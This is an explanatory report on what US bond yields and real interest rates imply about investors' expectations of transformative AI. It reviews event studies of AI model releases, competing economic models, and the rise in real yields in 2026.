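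The fall in bond yields reported in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) takes place over several weeks and starts before companies release their models. The paper describes it as happening on release days, which would make it much easier to attribute to the models. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond manager PIMCO, treats the fall as market evidence that AI may lower interest rates for some years, even if it raises growth later.

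### Open and closed models

The main sample of the 2026 version includes only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, asked whether releases of open models affect yields in the same way. He studied 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open, including models from Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

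Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The table shows his estimates of the total change in Treasury yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, with p-values in brackets.

| Maturity | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 10 years | −19.5 (below 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (below 0.01) |
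| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |

When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving an average change close to zero. This may help explain a puzzling result. By his calculation, estimates in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points in total, a large drop when yields averaged about 4.25%. If open models push yields back up, the total effect could be small.

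The rise in yields around open model releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. In a placebo test using median changes, the rise mostly stays within the range that random dates produce. The difference between open and closed models holds up better, although it too loses statistical significance without some of the releases. Yields on 30-year TIPS change only about half as much as ordinary Treasury yields, falling 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising 7 to 9 around open ones. Much of the effect on ordinary Treasuries therefore seems to come from expected inflation, which the theory about growth and extinction does not cover.

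If the result is real, it is hard to explain by differences in what the models can do, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from a model or how widely it will spread. Open models might also lead more firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push yields up. He accepts that the release dates may simply coincide with other market movements.

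He tried other splits, including by the model's performance, its distance from the best model of the time, and whether the Metaculus AGI date moved earlier or later. None made a consistent difference. Trying several splits makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance, but his p-values for the split between open and closed models are low enough to remain significant after a modest correction for multiple testing.

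Björkegren found no difference in yield changes by Metaculus forecast, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. This may be partly because he pooled open and closed models. Among closed models alone, yields fell more around releases that brought the AGI date closer, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they found the same pattern as before with weaker significance. Neither study includes any model from 2026. Those releases would test both splits more fairly, because the researchers chose the splits before seeing the new data.

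## Could fast AI growth leave interest rates unchanged or lower them?

Real yields fell around the AI model releases, even though the consumption-smoothing formula implies that they should rise when investors learn that AI will speed up growth. Investors may have become more pessimistic about growth, but several economists think the formula's assumptions are wrong. It treats the whole country as one household, so everyone who lends expects to get richer at the same pace as the economy. It also assumes that Treasury bonds are perfectly safe and that an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich.

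### When bond buyers miss out on the gains

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, drops the assumption that the economy can be modelled as a single household. In the abstract of his 2026 paper, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, while the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. If the people whose saving sets the safe rate own few of those assets, or their work loses value, they expect to become poorer and want to save more, which lowers the rate.

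Suppose owners of AI shares spend $40 of every $100 in the economy and workers spend the other $60. A year later, AI has raised total spending by 11%, to $111, but owners now spend $57 and workers $54. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending and people discount the future by 1% a year, workers would lend at interest rates as low as −9%, because they will need the money more next year. Owners would borrow at rates up to 44%.

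Inequality produces a low rate here only if something also stops owners from borrowing from workers. If owners could borrow freely, the two groups would keep trading until the rate reached about 12%, which is what the formula gives when everyone's spending grows by 11%. Risk could stop them, since owners who are unsure whether AI will make them rich would be reckless to spend the gains in advance. An equity premium above 20% also needs an explanation of this kind, because it means people pass up the chance to borrow at almost nothing and buy shares that return more than 20% on average.

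Maresca's result depends on how separate the two groups are. In the United States, the richest households own most shares and a lot of bonds, directly and through funds, so the likely winners from AI help set Treasury yields. AI companies are also borrowing heavily against future profits, while Maresca's result requires that owners not do this.

Safe bonds work as insurance for workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, because they would still be alive to spend the money. Shares can serve the same purpose. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI stocks in case AI reduces their own consumption.

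PIMCO applies the insurance argument to the neutral rate, the real short-term interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Its analysts expect households to save more while AI makes jobs less secure. They contrast this with the late 1990s, when new technology raised incomes widely. They see current share prices as a sign that a small group of owners will collect most of the gains this time.

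The evidence comes from the real interest rate that bond prices imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead. This rate rose by roughly 100 basis points after January 2023. It fell by about 100 basis points in total on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model, so it rose by about 200 on all the other days combined.

If this rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, 43 random days would add up to a change of about 39 basis points up or down, so a 100-point fall is larger than chance would usually produce. But news about AI also arrives on other days, for instance when a company borrows to build data centres, and some of the 200-point rise may come from that. PIMCO also estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a smaller term premium, which does not mean that investors expect a lower neutral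 rate. PIMCO calls AI "bond-bullish over the medium term", but it manages bonds for a living and so has a commercial interest in that view.

### A race for wealth that raises rates

A year earlier, Maresca had reached the opposite result with a model that shared many of the same features. In that model, AI takes over all human work, after which productivity grows by 30% a year. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, and each household's share depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the baseline, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour.

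Every household therefore wants to own more capital than its neighbours before that day. Bonds don't count as capital, so anyone who lends money gives up a chance to get ahead and wants a high interest rate in return. Since all households do the same, nobody ends up with a larger share. They save about 80% of output at the start, and the extra capital lowers the return on machines and buildings while the interest rate on loans stays high.

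The table shows interest rates in the first year of the model, using Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the Metaculus forecast for when AI arrives.

| How households share AI labour | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
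| In proportion to the fourth power of wealth | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The race adds most to one-year rates, which hardly move when households share AI labour equally.

The two papers find effects of opposite sign because they make different assumptions about who prices the bonds. In the 2025 model all households are identical, so each expects an equal share of the boom. In the 2026 model the households that price safe bonds expect to miss out on it. Real households differ, which favours the later paper. Maresca concedes that identical households are unrealistic and calls the 80% saving rate "admittedly extreme".

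The earlier model also fits the data badly if households believe the forecasts he used. Real one-year rates in the United States have been nowhere near 10%, and Americans save far less than 80% of output. He notes that the typical household probably does not share the forecasters' beliefs. If so, the model could still be right, because the race it describes would not have started yet.

### When the gains go to people who save them

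Interest rates could also fall without anyone becoming poorer if AI's gains go to people who save most of what they receive. In the economist Imas's example of a slump, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Moving $100 of income from workers to owners would then add $70 to the economy's saving, and interest rates would fall unless firms wanted to borrow at least $70 more.

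The MIT economist Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, builds a model on this idea. AI does work that people used to do, so a larger part of income goes to the owners of capital. They value wealth for its own sake, and the richer they get, the lower the return they accept for holding it. When the economy settles down, the interest rate is

interest rate = ρ ÷ (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

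Here ρ is the owners' impatience and θ measures how much they value wealth itself. If θ is zero, their wealth has no effect on the rate.

Caballero sets impatience at 7% and θ at 1. Solving the model with these values gives two stable outcomes. In one, firms hardly use AI, the owners' wealth is 1.30 (in the model's units) and the interest rate is 3.0%. In the other, firms have built a lot of AI capital, wealth is 1.71 and the rate is 2.6%. The second economy produces only about 10% more than the first, and workers' share of income is 62% instead of 67%. Caballero stresses that these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The gain in output is modest and happens only once, so the example is little help in predicting interest rates if the economy grew by 10% or 30% a year.

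Moving from the first outcome to the second also requires investors to overestimate AI's returns for a while, which raises share prices and leads firms to build data centres. If firms build enough before investors notice their mistake, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and their owners' saving keeps interest rates low from then on. If investors notice too early, the economy returns to where it started.

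Interest rates rise during the boom because firms compete for funds and owners have to cut their own spending to provide the money. A long bond's yield averages rates during the boom and after it. If the real rate went from 3% to 5% for five years and then settled at 2.6%, the real yield on a 30-year bond would still be about 3%.

Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero's paper as a possible explanation for why yields fell around model releases. That explanation fits Caballero's original abstract, in which owners' rising wealth lowers the return they require. The revised abstract puts more weight on the boom, in which optimism pushes the real rate up.

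Good evidence supports the assumption that the rich save more. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) used tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace where American savings came from. They found that saving by the top 1% had risen sharply since the 1980s and had raised demand for safe assets as much as the inflow of foreign savings did.

So far, though, the AI boom seems to be using up savings faster than it creates them. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that data-centre investment is pushing rates up, although weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. People whose wealth has grown are also spending more, which doesn't fit a savings glut.

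### Safer government debt

The mechanisms so far change how much people want to save. Lustig, Kung and Paron argue instead that faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower, so Treasury yields can fall even if the interest rate on a truly riskless loan rises.

Investors who hold government debt depend on future budget surpluses, meaning taxes minus all spending except interest. Tax revenue grows with the economy, while most spending depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides. Lustig, Kung and Paron use Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Social Security, the state pension, responds slowly to growth because wages determine a new pensioner's first payment, while later increases follow inflation.

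By one estimate, 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would make government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. With 0.5 points, it would be worth $6.5 trillion more, and debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. These gains assume that real interest rates rise with growth, roughly one for one in the long run. If interest rates did not change, the gain from 0.1 points would be $2.5 trillion.

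In the main text, Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that the smaller gain would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, but in the notes they put the fall at 101. The lower figure fits their own numbers better. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's $32.1 trillion market value. Payments on Treasuries are roughly six years away on average, so a fall in yields of about 70 basis points would raise their prices by 4%. Lustig, Kung and Paron also give two figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth, 1.07 and 1.53, so their estimates are best treated as rough.

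On this view, small upgrades to growth forecasts could explain the fall in yields. Lustig, Kung and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over 15 days around a release. If yields fall 70 basis points for each tenth of a point of added growth, investors would have raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 points per release. Under the standard formula, Andrews and Farboodi's estimates instead imply that investors cut their forecasts by 0.049 points.

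Bondholders would also gain from uncertainty about growth alone. By the same calculation, one extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while one point less lowers it by 87%. If investors thought the two equally likely, the debt would be worth about 10% more than if they were sure that growth would not change.

The estimate becomes implausible for larger changes in growth. At the same ratio, 0.5 points of extra growth would lower yields by 350 basis points, taking a ten-year yield from 4.5% to 1%. Investors probably expect Congress to raise taxes or cut spending eventually, whatever happens with AI. Faster growth would then replace some of those tax increases or spending cuts, so the value of the debt would rise less than the estimate implies.

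Congress could also give the windfall away. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. A worse case for the budget is that AI shifts income from wages to profits. Taxes on wages supply most federal revenue, and people who lost their jobs would need support, so the government's finances could worsen even as the economy grew. PIMCO finds the fiscal argument plausible but notes that it leaves out any such rise in transfer payments. The case for safer Treasuries is therefore weakest in the kind of economy that Maresca describes in 2026.

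There is also a limit to how far safer public finances can lower Treasury yields. Acharya and Laarits, whose work appears in NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, split a Treasury yield into a risk-free rate, compensation for default risk, and a "convenience yield", the return investors give up because Treasuries are easy to sell and widely accepted as collateral. The convenience yield is usually 10 to 40 basis points. Safer public finances affect the second and third parts, and the premium for inflation risk. If growth rose from 2% to 30%, the risk-free rate would rise by about 15 percentage points even with the weak relationship that Chow and colleagues measured (0.53 points for each point of growth), and better public finances could offset very little of that.

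### New goods and rising expectations

The standard formula assumes that people who spend more get less from each extra dollar. The writer Nicholas Decker, quoted on Marginal Revolution, objects that growth also brings better products. If a future dollar buys more enjoyment than one does today, people have a reason to save for the future, and interest rates could fall as AGI arrives.

This argument works better for new products than for improved ones. A better television at the same price gives more enjoyment per dollar, but it also leaves the viewer more satisfied, which reduces the benefit of spending more. The two effects cancel if risk aversion is 1, but if it is 2 the second effect is larger and the better television makes an extra dollar worth less.

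Fast growth can raise interest rates less if it also brings new products that people want to buy. The household that expected its spending to rise from $50,000 to $65,000 wanted about 31% interest to lend. Suppose it now spends $500 on each of 100 goods. If AI brings 30 new goods that it likes just as much, it will still spend $500 on each good next year and will lend at 1%. With 15 new goods, it wants about 14%. For interest rates to fall below their old level, new goods would have to arrive faster than incomes grow.

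Habits can have a similar effect. Suppose a man spends $50,000 in a town where the normal standard is $45,000, and he cares only about the $5,000 above that. If growth raises his spending to $65,000 and the standard to $60,000, he is still $5,000 above it, so an extra dollar matters to him as much as before and the growth adds nothing to the interest he wants. But if the standard rises only to $50,000, he is $15,000 above it, an extra dollar is worth a third as much to him, and he wants about 200% interest. Habits hold interest rates down only if people get used to being rich almost as fast as they become rich. Sudden growth from AI might leave them no time to adjust, and habits would then push rates up further.

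Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues themselves list certain habit models and models with a growing variety of goods as cases where AI growth might not raise real rates. They also list models with short-sighted consumers, who do not plan for a boom and so would not borrow against it.

The decades that Chow and colleagues studied also had new goods, rising standards and many people who did not plan ahead, yet real rates rose by about half a point for each point of expected growth. These forces may partly explain why the figure is half a point and not a whole one. AI growth would have to bring far more novelty per dollar than earlier growth did to remove the link altogether.

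### How the explanations fit the model releases

Besides Treasury and TIPS yields, Andrews and Farboodi looked at other prices, including the cost of five-year credit default swaps, which insure investors against default by the US government, and the corporate bond spread, the extra yield on companies' bonds over Treasuries. The table compares what each explanation implies would happen after good news about AI with what happened around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus date for AGI moved closer.

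| Explanation | Real yields | Cost of insuring against US default | Corporate bond spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers miss the gains | Fall | Little change | Wider if people become more wary of risk |
| Wealthy savers | Rise during the boom, fall later | Little change | No clear implication |
| Safer public finances | Fall | Falls | Wider, as only Treasuries become safer |
| New goods or habits | Rise less than expected, or fall | No change | No change |
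| What happened | Fell | No strong pattern | Slightly narrower, not statistically significant |

The fiscal explanation fits the prices worst. Yields on investment-grade corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields, which suggests a cause that affects all lending. Lower expected inflation accounts for 39 of the 101 basis points in the breakdown by Lustig, Kung and Paron, but it cannot explain why TIPS yields fell too. Breakeven inflation fell at long maturities after good AI news, as they would expect, but it fell more consistently, and at all maturities, around the 13 releases that pushed back the expected date of AGI.

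This evidence is not conclusive. The insurance contract covers only five years, while the improvement in public finances would take decades. Andrews and Farboodi reply that five-year Treasury yields fell too. They acknowledge that good AI news might make companies that borrow heavily for AI look safer. That would narrow corporate spreads and hide a change in the government's risk.

Share prices don't fit well with the explanations based on who gets rich. If good AI news made owners richer, and they or the people left behind then bought more bonds, shares should have jumped on the same news, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia did no better than on random dates. Caballero's model also fits the timing poorly, because real yields fell most at short maturities, where a boom should push rates up first.

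The explanations based on new goods and habits fit the fall in yields only in their strongest form, because a weaker link between growth and saving would have left yields flat. None of the four explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news.

### What is left of the interest-rate signal

If Lustig, Kung and Paron are right, Treasuries are the wrong bonds for researchers to study. The riskless real rate would still rise with growth, and the rise would appear in measures that do not depend on US public finances, such as corporate yields minus default risk and expected inflation. In Caballero's model, real rates should be high while AI companies are building, so they are still mostly informative during that period. A low short-term real rate would be evidence against an AI boom today, but a low long-term rate might only reflect the low rates that follow a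 boom.

Interest rates are a much weaker guide to investors' expectations about AI if bond buyers expect to miss the gains. A safe rate near zero would then fit growth of 11%, and it would no longer rule out extinction risk. Fear of extinction pushes the real rate up, while bond buyers' fear of losing their income pushes it down, so investors with both fears could accept the same yield as investors with neither. If AI creates new goods, the rate becomes a weaker signal of growth in proportion to how much novelty AI brings. It remains a signal of extinction risk, because people have no reason to save for products they don't expect to live to buy.

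The more seriously an outsider takes these models, therefore, the less low yields should change her opinion. Suppose she starts with a 30% belief that investors expect transformative AI soon. If she is certain of the standard formula, low real yields reduce that belief to close to zero. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that yields would stay low even if investors expected transformative AI soon, her belief falls to about 18%. If she puts that chance at 20%, it falls to about 8%.

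High yields would be more informative than low ones. Most of these mechanisms explain why real rates might not rise, so a 30-year real rate of 2% or 3% is consistent with almost any belief about AI. A sustained rate of 10% would be hard to explain without fast growth, extinction risk or a scramble for capital.

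## Why are real interest rates high in 2026, and does AI explain it?

On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at a ten-year auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), an article on the investment site Aktiencheck. *US-Anleihen* (2026), using Trading Economics data, reports that four days later real yields in the market were 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for thirty. Real yields would rise if investors came to believe in short AI timelines, but they would also rise for several reasons unrelated to AI.

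The table shows the ten-year yield from the pandemic onwards. The 2022 figure is a market yield from Chow and colleagues' essay. The other figures come from investingLive's *US treasury auctions off $13 billion of 10 year tips at -0.805%* (2021) and *US treasury auctions off $15B of 10 year TIPS* (2023), the US Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025 and 2026) and Aktiencheck.

| Date | Ten-year real yield | Source |
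|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | −0.805% | investingLive |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | Chow and colleagues |
| November 2023 | 2.18% | investingLive |
| November 2025 | 1.843% | US Treasury |
| March 2026 | 1.896% | US Treasury |
| May 2026 | 2.169% | US Treasury |
| July 2026 | 2.438% | *US-Inflationsanleihen* |
| September 2026 | 2.653% | *US-Inflationsanleihen* |
| November 2026 | 2.903% | *US-Inflationsanleihen* |

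The 30-year real yield took a similar path. *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026), from the little-known data site Commodities Chart, puts its low at −0.59% in December 2021. It was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), by the financial journalist David Enna, reports that the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at that yield in August 2026, the highest since October 2001.

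The ten-year yield rose 3.7 percentage points between May 2021 and November 2026, mostly in two stages. The first stage added about 2.4 points by the end of 2022. ChatGPT had been public for only a month by then, so expectations about AI can explain very little of that rise. The second stage began in the spring of 2026 and added about a point, and AI is a more plausible cause of it.

### Oil, inflation and the Federal Reserve

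War with Iran pushed up oil prices in 2026, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $114 a barrel in late October. US consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October by the PCE index, the measure the Federal Reserve targets. By 24 November traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise in December at about 95%. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening*, published in September, told bond investors to worry about energy costs, inflation and government borrowing before AI.

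Higher inflation alone should not raise TIPS yields, but the central bank's response can, because investors won't hold a long bond at a low yield if they expect a series of short ones to pay more. Breakeven inflation was only 2.15% at the November auction, the lowest at a ten-year auction since January 2021. Investors apparently expected inflation to fall back and the Federal Reserve to keep real rates high until it did.

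Enna thinks 2.15% is far too low to be an actual inflation forecast and attributes it to market turmoil that week. If he is right, the TIPS yield overstates the real interest rate. With an ordinary ten-year yield of 4.92% and true expected inflation of 2.5%, the real rate would be about 2.4% instead of 2.8%.

Rate rises also do little to explain the increase in the longest bond yields. If the Federal Reserve held the real short rate one point higher for three years and then brought it back down, the ten-year yield would rise by about 0.3 points and the 30-year yield by about 0.1. Between 3 April and 23 November, the ten-year yield rose by 0.81 points and the 30-year yield by 0.52. A three-year increase would explain the 30-year rise only if real short rates were about five points higher throughout, which nobody expects. Investors must also either expect real rates to stay higher for decades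 or want a larger term premium.

### Government borrowing

Brooks blames the government's finances. He thinks buyers of long Treasuries now demand a premium for the risk that public debt grows out of control, and he expects that problem to outlast the war. The Treasury has to finance a deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year. Britain is in a similar position, and in September its 20- and 30-year yields reached their highest since 1998.

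In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026), Jens Christensen of the San Francisco Fed and Glenn Rudebusch of the Brookings Institution tested how far fiscal news explains higher rates. They used four models to remove the term premium from daily TIPS prices, which leaves the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, a measure of the neutral rate. This rate rose by an average of 116 basis points between its low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. They then listed 52 dates of fiscal news, such as the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021 and the official cost estimates of the 2025 tax bill, and added up the changes in this rate from the day before each date to the day after.

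Those windows account for 23 of the 116 basis points, about a fifth. Christensen and Rudebusch included a broad set of dates and think even this share may be too high. The average daily change in the windows is too small to distinguish from zero.

This is weaker evidence against Brooks's argument than it seems, because he is talking about a risk premium and the measure of the neutral rate deliberately excludes premiums. In the same windows, the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 65 basis points, although that rise isn't statistically significant either. The data also stop in September 2025, before the second stage began.

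In August, the day before the 30-year auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term debt. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by about 9 basis points, but part of the fall had reversed by the next morning. Enna estimates the extra buying at about $2 billion a week, which is tiny relative to the total debt, so the initial fall probably had more to do with what traders thought the Treasury might do next than with the purchases themselves.

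### Borrowing by AI companies

Companies building data centres compete with the government for the same savings. *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (Enna, 2026) attributes July's yield partly to debt sold by firms building AI and to tension in the Middle East. Roytburg also links part of the rise in real rates since 2021 to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

Brooks doubts that this borrowing matters much. It appears in national statistics as companies saving less, or spending more than they save, and he finds that corporate borrowing by this measure is far below its level in the internet bubble of the early 2000s. But government borrowing is large compared with the past.

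His comparison shows that companies are a smaller drain on savings than they once were, but they could still have contributed to the recent rise in yields, which depends on how much demand for savings has changed. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $575 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2022, an increase equal to nearly 2% of US GDP. If they pay for it out of profits they would otherwise have returned to shareholders or lent, they put upward pressure on interest rates without becoming net borrowers.

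Even if hyperscalers are raising real yields, that is little evidence about AI timelines, since any construction boom would raise yields too. The effect should be strongest at short and medium maturities, because the construction boom will not last thirty years.

### Expectations of faster growth

Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in 2026 that AI would raise the demand for capital and that he had modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower for longer.

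Christensen and Rudebusch also ran their test on AI news, using 26 release dates from ChatGPT to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Their measures of the neutral rate fell by 23 to 35 basis points over the release windows. Most of the dates come from Andrews and Farboodi, so this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. It does show that the fall also appears in three-day windows, which leave much less room for unrelated news than windows of six or twelve weeks. They also dated the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash to December 2024 instead of January 2025, which separates it from the DeepSeek crash.

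The neutral rate also fell around Federal Reserve meetings, by 23 basis points on average. Overall it rose by 116 basis points, despite falling around AI releases and rising only modestly on fiscal news. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as shifts in saving and investment or greater friction in trade and finance. They acknowledge that investors may also learn about AI gradually, from earnings calls and rumours, which a list of release dates would miss.

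Fear of extinction could also have contributed to the rise in real yields. GlobalCapital mentions an AI researcher who puts the chance of AI "killing all humans" within a decade above 10%. If every bond investor put it at 10%, the ten-year real yield would be about one percentage point higher. The yield rose by roughly that much in the year to November 2026, but this is weak evidence that fear of extinction raised it. Yields were already climbing in the spring and summer, as the war pushed up inflation, and the debate about slowing AI that GlobalCapital was reporting on began only in September.

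### What happened when AI shares fell

Researchers could use the fall in AI shares in October and November to separate some of these causes. If expectations about AI were keeping yields high, yields should have dropped when investors became less optimistic about AI companies.

Two accounts of those weeks seem to contradict each other. Writing on 7 November, Brooks says the sell-off after the midterm elections had essentially no impact on yields. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields tumbled in October as AI shares fell and frightened investors bought Treasuries. Auction yields on ordinary ten-year notes also fell, from 5.300% in October to 5.020% on 10 November, according to RTTNews' *Ten-Year Note Auction Attracts Below Average Demand* (2026).

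MarketWatch's account starts from early October, when ordinary Treasury yields stood at a 24-year high, while Brooks looks only at election week, after most of that drop had happened.

They also concern different maturities. Brooks's chart shows two-year and ten-year yields falling in election week, but not the yield that bond prices imply for the ten-year period starting ten years from now. He relies on that forward yield because he is trying to explain why very long yields are high. His chart is therefore consistent with AI spending having raised the yields that cover the next few years. Investors who expected slower permits for data centres would have expected less borrowing in the late 2020s and little change in the late 2030s.

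A fall in yields alongside shares wouldn't prove that AI had been keeping yields high. Investors who sell shares in a panic often buy Treasuries, whatever caused the panic. Oil prices also mattered, since Brent fell from $114 in late October to about $94 on 12 November, which eased inflation fears.

Brooks's second test uses the US government's jobs report of Friday 6 November, which showed that the economy had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, slightly more than usual after a surprise of that size. He argues that if US growth depended on AI, investors who had just lost faith in AI would have reacted less to the report. This is weak evidence because it is a single data point, and traders may have been relieved that the rest of the economy was healthy.

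The following weeks fit his view better. By 12 November strong inflation and jobs figures had pushed the ordinary ten-year yield back up to 5.10%, on a day when technology shares were falling again. The 2.903% auction came a week later, with AI shares still far below their October peak. That record doesn't mean real yields were higher in November than in early October, because the Treasury held no ten-year TIPS auction in between. But enthusiasm for AI is hard to see as the main reason yields rose while AI shares were falling.

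### What a yield of 3.2% would imply

The 30-year bond example can also run backwards, from a yield to a probability. It assumes that transformative AI arrives in year ten, after which the short rate is 20%, or never arrives. At a real yield of 3.2%, investors pay $38.87 today for $100 in 30 years. If they saw no chance of transformative AI and the real rate without it were 2%, they would pay $55.21, and if they were certain of it they would pay $2.14. The implied chance is

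(55.21 − 38.87) ÷ (55.21 − 2.14) = 31%

That would be a remarkable belief for bond investors to hold, but the calculation attributes the whole gap between 2% and 3.2% to AI. The table shows the results for other assumed rates in a world without transformative AI.

| Real rate without transformative AI | Implied chance of transformative AI in year ten |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 41% |
| 2.0% | 31% |
| 2.5% | 19% |
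| 2.75% | 13% |
| 3.0% | 6% |
| 3.2% | 0% |

Reasonable choices of baseline give very different answers. Commodities Chart puts the average 30-year real yield since 1999 at 1.72%, which would make the implied chance 37%. Using the December 2025 average of 2.58% would give 17%, but only if the war, inflation and deficits of 2026 added nothing to yields. If together they added 0.6 points, the implied chance from that baseline would be close to zero.

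The arrival date matters nearly as much. Suppose investors think that transformative AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. With a 2% baseline, a yield of 3.2% then implies a 1.5% chance each year, or about 14% over ten years instead of 31%.

Real yields can be more than a percentage point above their 2026 level without investors expecting transformative AI, as happened in January 2000. Near the peak of the internet boom, the 30-year real yield reached 4.39%. Commodities Chart's *US 10-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026) gives 4.40% for the ten-year yield, and Trading Economics has almost the same figure. With a 2% baseline, the formula converts 4.39% into a 52% chance of transformative AI by 2010, which investors in 2000 did not believe. They were lending to a fast-growing economy in the middle of an investment boom, and TIPS were still a new security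 that paid buyers extra for being hard to sell.

### Growth of 5% and growth of 30%

Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March that the 30-year real rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought it was still well within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations for AI common in San Francisco. He thinks growth could speed up dramatically in the long run if AI comes close to automating all human labour, but he doesn't think bond prices reflect strong confidence that this will happen in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even the next twenty.

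Real rates were higher by September, but his conclusion was the same. AI executives had been talking about growth of 5%, 10% or more, and he told Roytburg that with growth that fast, real rates would be near 10% and the effect would "just swamp everything else".

This argument is convincing for growth of 10% or 30%, but much less so for 5%, because real rates have risen since 2021 by at least as much as 5% growth would add. But most of that rise came before the AI boom, and the neutral rate rose by only about 1.2 points in Christensen and Rudebusch's models. Both facts count against the idea that investors already expect 5% growth. Even the 1.2-point rise would correspond to about two extra points of growth under the relationship that Chow and colleagues measured, if nothing else had contributed to the rise.

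Halperin told the Mercatus Center that he can easily imagine something like the late 1990s, with growth surging to around 4% and AI companies making a lot of money. Real yields of about 3% are consistent with such a boom, since they were higher during the last one.

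## How much weight does the market's verdict deserve?

Real yields of about 3% suggest that bond investors don't expect explosive growth or extinction soon. Someone who believes in short timelines has reason to take this evidence seriously only if better-informed investors could have made money by correcting the price.

### Why the price may be right

Chow and colleagues base their case on the size of the missed profit, about $1 trillion, which they doubt professional traders would leave unclaimed. For each percentage point that yields rise, a bond's price falls by roughly 1% per year of its duration, a measure of how many years away its payments are. Privately held Treasuries had an average duration of about four years and a total value of $17 trillion, so a three-point rise would cut their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. If yields rose only on bonds with more than ten years to run, owners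 would lose about half of that, which gives the paper's $1 trillion estimate.

They also cite cases in which investors worked out something the public hadn't been told. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seem to have shown which contractor was responsible before any official finding. In 1954, after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian concluded from the prices that the bomb contained lithium. His employer, the research institute RAND, suppressed his paper on it.

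In both cases the answer already existed, some people knew it, and traders could expect to profit within months. But nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a bond trader who is right about it may wait ten years for proof. Chow and colleagues list tests of how well markets forecast over long periods as future research.

The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether a price is right without a theory of what the right price would be. So low yields could mean that investors reject short timelines, or that the theory linking timelines to yields is wrong.

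### Why nobody may be paid to correct it

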